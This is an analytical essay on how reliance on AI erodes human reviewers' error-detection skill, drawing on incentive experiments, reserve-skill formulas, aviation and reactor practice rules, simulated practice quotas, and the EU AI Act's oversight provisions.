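A bonus of θ = λ/P_H for each correct answer she works out herself removes the distortion. Like the reward per find, this bonus rises as skill falls. For effort worth 1 penny, it is about 1.1 pence for someone who is right 90 percent of the time and 10 pence for someone who is right 10 percent of the time. The reward per find also grows as the AI improves, but this bonus doesn't, because she earns it even when the AI was right. The employer therefore pays for a lot of work that the AI had already done correctly.

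Holstein and colleagues tested bonuses on 180 people recruited online, 60 in each of three groups. Participants had five minutes to sort up to 30 distorted photographs into 16 categories. For each photograph, they saw the AI's answer and its confidence, then chose to accept the answer or sort the photograph themselves. The first group earned 6 pence per correct answer. The second earned 3 pence per correct answer, plus 3 pence if they had sorted the photograph themselves. The third earned 3 pence per correct answer, plus 6 pence for sorting the photograph themselves, but only when the AI's confidence was low.

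| | No bonus | Bonus on every photograph | Bonus where AI confidence was low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's answer without trying | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Correct answers | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Correct where people usually beat the AI | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
| Photographs completed | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

The effect on reliance was large, but overall accuracy changed by about one percentage point in either direction. The paper reports the accuracy differences as statistically significant. That is hard to accept, because they are about a tenth of a standard deviation, and 60 people per group would ordinarily be far too few to detect differences that small. The 7-point gain where people usually beat the AI is more interesting, but it is only a quarter of a standard deviation and needs replication.

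Some of the extra effort was also fake. In the group with a bonus on every photograph, people chose to solve the task and then gave the AI's answer 45 percent of the time, compared with 17 percent in the group without a bonus. Some of these matches were honest agreement, but several participants wrote that they chose to solve the task just to collect the bonus. An employer who pays for careful checks could face the same problem, because people can fake the sign of effort that earns the payment.

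The experiment shows that incentives change effort quickly, but not that they restore skill, because the session took about 12 minutes and the participants had not lost their ability to recognise everyday objects. The participants correspond to a reviewer in the first weeks after she stops, when a small raise is enough to get her reviewing again. A comparable test of lapsed reviewers would need people who had gone months or years without practice.

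### When a temporary push is enough

If both a skilled and a dependent state are stable under the old conditions, the employer needs to change the conditions only temporarily. Suppose the AI's error rate has returned to 10 percent and the reviewer's skill is at the floor. At the old reward of $50, a check earns her an average of 50 cents, so she doesn't check. A reward of $100 raises that to $1, which is just enough for her to start checking. Her detection rate passes 20 percent in less than three months, and she will then keep checking even if the employer returns the reward to $50. At 1,000 items a month, the employer pays about $4,000 in rewards over the period of higher rewards.

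A somewhat longer push makes relapse less likely. If the push ended when she detected exactly 20 percent of errors, a holiday could bring her back below that level. After nearly six months she detects 30 percent, and could then go more than a year without practice before falling below 20 percent.

The same intervention fails at an error rate of 2 percent, because even a fully practised reviewer won't check for $50. The employer has to raise the reward permanently, and the size of the new reward determines how long the employer must also require her to check.

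| Permanent reward per find at 2% errors | Longest lapse it can reverse by itself | Required checking needed from the floor |
|---|---|---|
| $50 | None | No period is long enough |
| $60 | 2 months | 50 months |
| $75 | 7 months | 25 months |
| $100 | 14 months | 14 months |
| $150 | 25 months | 7 months |
| $300 | 50 months | 2 months |

An employer with a $150 limit who has missed the 25-month deadline can still bring the reviewer back by requiring seven months of careful checking.

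In Huang and Vishnoi's model, the basin boundary depends on both a person's skill and how much she delegates, and heavy enough reliance can move even a highly skilled person towards dependence. A push in that model therefore has to change her working habits as well as her skill. If she takes a three-month course and then goes back to leaving nearly everything to the AI, she can lose what she learned.

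### Skill to hold in reserve

Neither pay nor training can improve the checks that a reviewer makes today. If an organisation has to detect errors from the first day that it depends on people, it needs enough skill in advance. Gan and Gan derive a rule for how much. Let K* be the capability the organisation needs, q the share of capability that survives each period, and L the number of periods before new training takes effect. With no training already under way, it must hold at least

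K = K* / q^(L−1)

when the automated checker fails. In their example, the organisation needs a capability of 1, loses 10 percent per period and waits four periods for training to help. If it starts with exactly 1, it has 0.9, 0.81 and 0.729 in the next three periods and falls short in all of them. If it starts with 1.372, it has just enough in the third period, and the new training takes effect in the fourth. With a delay of 12 periods, it would need to start with almost 3.2.

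Training already under way reduces the requirement. If trainees will add 0.2 in the next period, the organisation in the example needs to start with only about 1.15. A plan to begin training after the checker fails doesn't reduce it, because the plan can't help with decisions made before the training takes effect. The requirement also falls if the failure ends sooner or if checking by hand rebuilds skill right away.

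The rule is stated in terms of capability, which Gan and Gan's detection formula converts into the share of errors people find. At a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, an organisation that wants to find at least 50 percent of errors throughout the four periods has to start at about 60 percent, and one that wants to find at least 90 percent has to start at about 96 percent.

An organisation without such a reserve can accept more false alarms for a while to catch more errors. In Gan and Gan's illustration, reviewers who have relied on the strongest checker find 21.5 percent of errors when it fails. Allowing them to wrongly flag 20 percent of sound items instead of 5 percent raises this to 50.6 percent. The false alarms cause delay, since someone has to recheck one sound item in five.

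### Practice rules in aviation and nuclear power

Regulators of some dangerous work require regular practice rather than relying on incentives, and Gan and Gan describe two sets of American rules that do this. To serve on a type of aircraft, an airline pilot must have made at least three takeoffs and landings in that type within the previous 90 days. A licensed reactor operator must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts in the role each calendar quarter. An operator who falls short has to complete 40 hours under supervision before returning to duty. Reactor operators also take an operating test every year and practise specified abnormal events, on a simulator where necessary.

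The reactor rule requires 56 to 60 hours a quarter, roughly a tenth of full-time work. It also catches lapses early. In the worked model, a reviewer loses about 11 percentage points of detection after a quarter without practice and 56 points after two years. Forty supervised hours may be enough after a short lapse, but in the model, a reviewer whose skill has fallen to the floor would gain less than one percentage point from a week of practice.

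Neither set of rules shows how much practice is enough for someone who reviews AI. Counting takeoffs and landings doesn't show how much a pilot flies by hand. In 2013, the Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to include more manual flying in their operations and training. Three years later, government auditors found that the agency had no process to ensure that pilots stayed proficient at it and could not easily find out how often they practised. A rule that counted an AI reviewer's shifts would have the same weakness, because the reviewer could spend a whole shift approving work without reading it.

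Gan and Gan suggest adapting three parts of the reactor rules: a minimum amount of checking without the automated aid, a regular unaided test, and a supervised return for anyone who falls below the minimum. They would base the minimum on the share of errors reviewers have to detect rather than on hours.

In the worked model, a modest quota of required checks can ensure that incentives will still get a reviewer to resume checking voluntarily, but keeping her good at it takes a much larger quota. If the employer makes her check a share a of all items, her detection rate settles at 0.1 + 0.8a. Checking an eighth of items keeps the rate at 20 percent, so a $50 reward will get her to resume if the error rate returns to 10 percent. If she checks 29 percent of items, a $150 reward will be enough at a 2 percent error rate, however long she has gone without a reward. To stay at 80 percent detection,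 she has to check 87.5 percent of items.

Park and colleagues simulated practice quotas in a population using an AI with a capability of 0.9, on a scale where full human skill is 1 and people start at about 0.8.

| Share of tasks people must do without AI | Skill at the end of the simulation |
|---|---|
| None, apart from AI outages in 5% of periods | 0.16 |
| 10% | 0.22 |
| 20% | 0.31 |
| 30% | 0.42 |
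| 40% | 0.53 |

The paper emphasises that, in its simulations, a 20 percent quota, or one day a week without AI, preserves 92 percent more skill than no quota. But the population still loses more than 60 percent of its initial skill, which doesn't fit the introduction's claim that such a quota preserves "the majority of human capability". Even with a 40 percent quota, people lose about a third of their skill.

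In this simulation, the first 10 percent of practice adds only about 0.06 to skill, while the steps from 20 to 30 percent and from 30 to 40 percent add about 0.11 each, so a small quota helps little. Park and colleagues estimate that a day without AI lowers that day's productivity by about 20 percent, so a 20 percent quota, or one day in a five-day week, would lower the week's productivity by about 4 percent. All these numbers come from the model, whose threshold depends on its simulated noise and starting skill, and no experiment has tested the quota on people.

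### What European law asks of overseers

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively, and it mentions the tendency to rely too much on automated output. Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support".

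Neither article applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed both without changing their wording. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the rules for high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III will apply from 2 December 2027, and those for high-risk AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2028. A system on the market by the relevant date will be covered only if its design later changes significantly, but public authorities must make the systems they use comply by 2 August 2030.

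Article 26 requires overseers who "have" the necessary competence, so the duty arguably continues after they are appointed. But it sets no detection rate, no test and no minimum amount of practice. If an expert appointed in 2028 lost most of her skill by 2030, her employer might have no record of it.

The article also addresses skill more directly than willingness. A reviewer with competence, training and authority may still find that careful checking isn't worth the effort. An employer could treat time and suitable pay as part of the "necessary support", but the text doesn't mention either.

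A separate duty on AI literacy already applies, and the 2026 amendment weakened it. Organisations must now take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, but don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. Even someone who understands how AI systems work may be unable to find a fault in a particular program or X-ray.

The Commission has to issue guidelines on the high-risk requirements, and under the European Union's amendment these will cover Articles 14 and 26. The Commission could use them to ask for periodic unaided tests, records of practice and a supervised return after a long absence. Without such measures, an organisation could formally meet the competence requirement with a reviewer who can no longer do the job.

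### When to let the skill go

Keeping reviewers in practice costs money, and sometimes the money is better spent elsewhere. Suppose an AI makes an error in 10 percent of items, but a second automated checker catches 99 percent of those errors. Only one item in 1,000 then still has an error when it reaches the reviewer. At $1 a check, even a fully skilled reviewer who catches 90 percent of errors costs $1,111 for each one she finds, so her review pays for itself only if a missed error costs more than that.

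Her skill may still be worth keeping as insurance. Suppose an escaped error costs the employer $50 and she handles 1,000 items a month. Keeping her in full practice then costs about $955 a month after subtracting the harm she prevents. If the checker fails permanently, the error rate returns to 10 percent. If the employer has let her skill fall to its minimum by then, it loses about $80,000 while she relearns, even if it makes her check everything from the first day. In the worked model, paying for practice is cheaper only if the checker fails within about seven years.

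This result depends heavily on how quickly she regains lost skill. If she relearns four times as fast as in the worked model, the loss during recovery is at most $20,000, and letting her skill lapse is cheaper unless the checker fails within about two months. The comparison also assumes that reading almost faultless work keeps her in practice. If it doesn't, the employer needs exercises with planted faults, which may cost less than having her read everything.

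The case for letting reviewers' skills lapse is stronger if the employer can stop work when the checker fails. A company that can delay a software release for a month doesn't need reviewers who are ready that day, but a hospital can't postpone every urgent scan. Gan and Gan accept that the reserve of human reviewers can be small or zero if a second checking method remains informative, if the organisation can safely delay or suspend the service, or if outside experts can arrive before the next important decision. They find no general reason to maximise the share of work that people do.

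The other safeguard has to fail independently of the one it replaces. Two automated checkers that rely on the same incorrect reference material can miss the same error, and an outage at a shared supplier can disable both. If every company in an industry plans to hire the same outside specialists in an emergency, most will find nobody available.

A checker can also lose accuracy without going offline, for example when the work shifts into areas where nobody has validated the checker. Gan and Gan recommend testing the checker repeatedly on new cases from current work. Those cases need reliable answers, and for many kinds of work only a skilled person can supply them. An employer that lets most of its reviewers lose the skill may therefore still have to keep a few skilled enough to test the checker.
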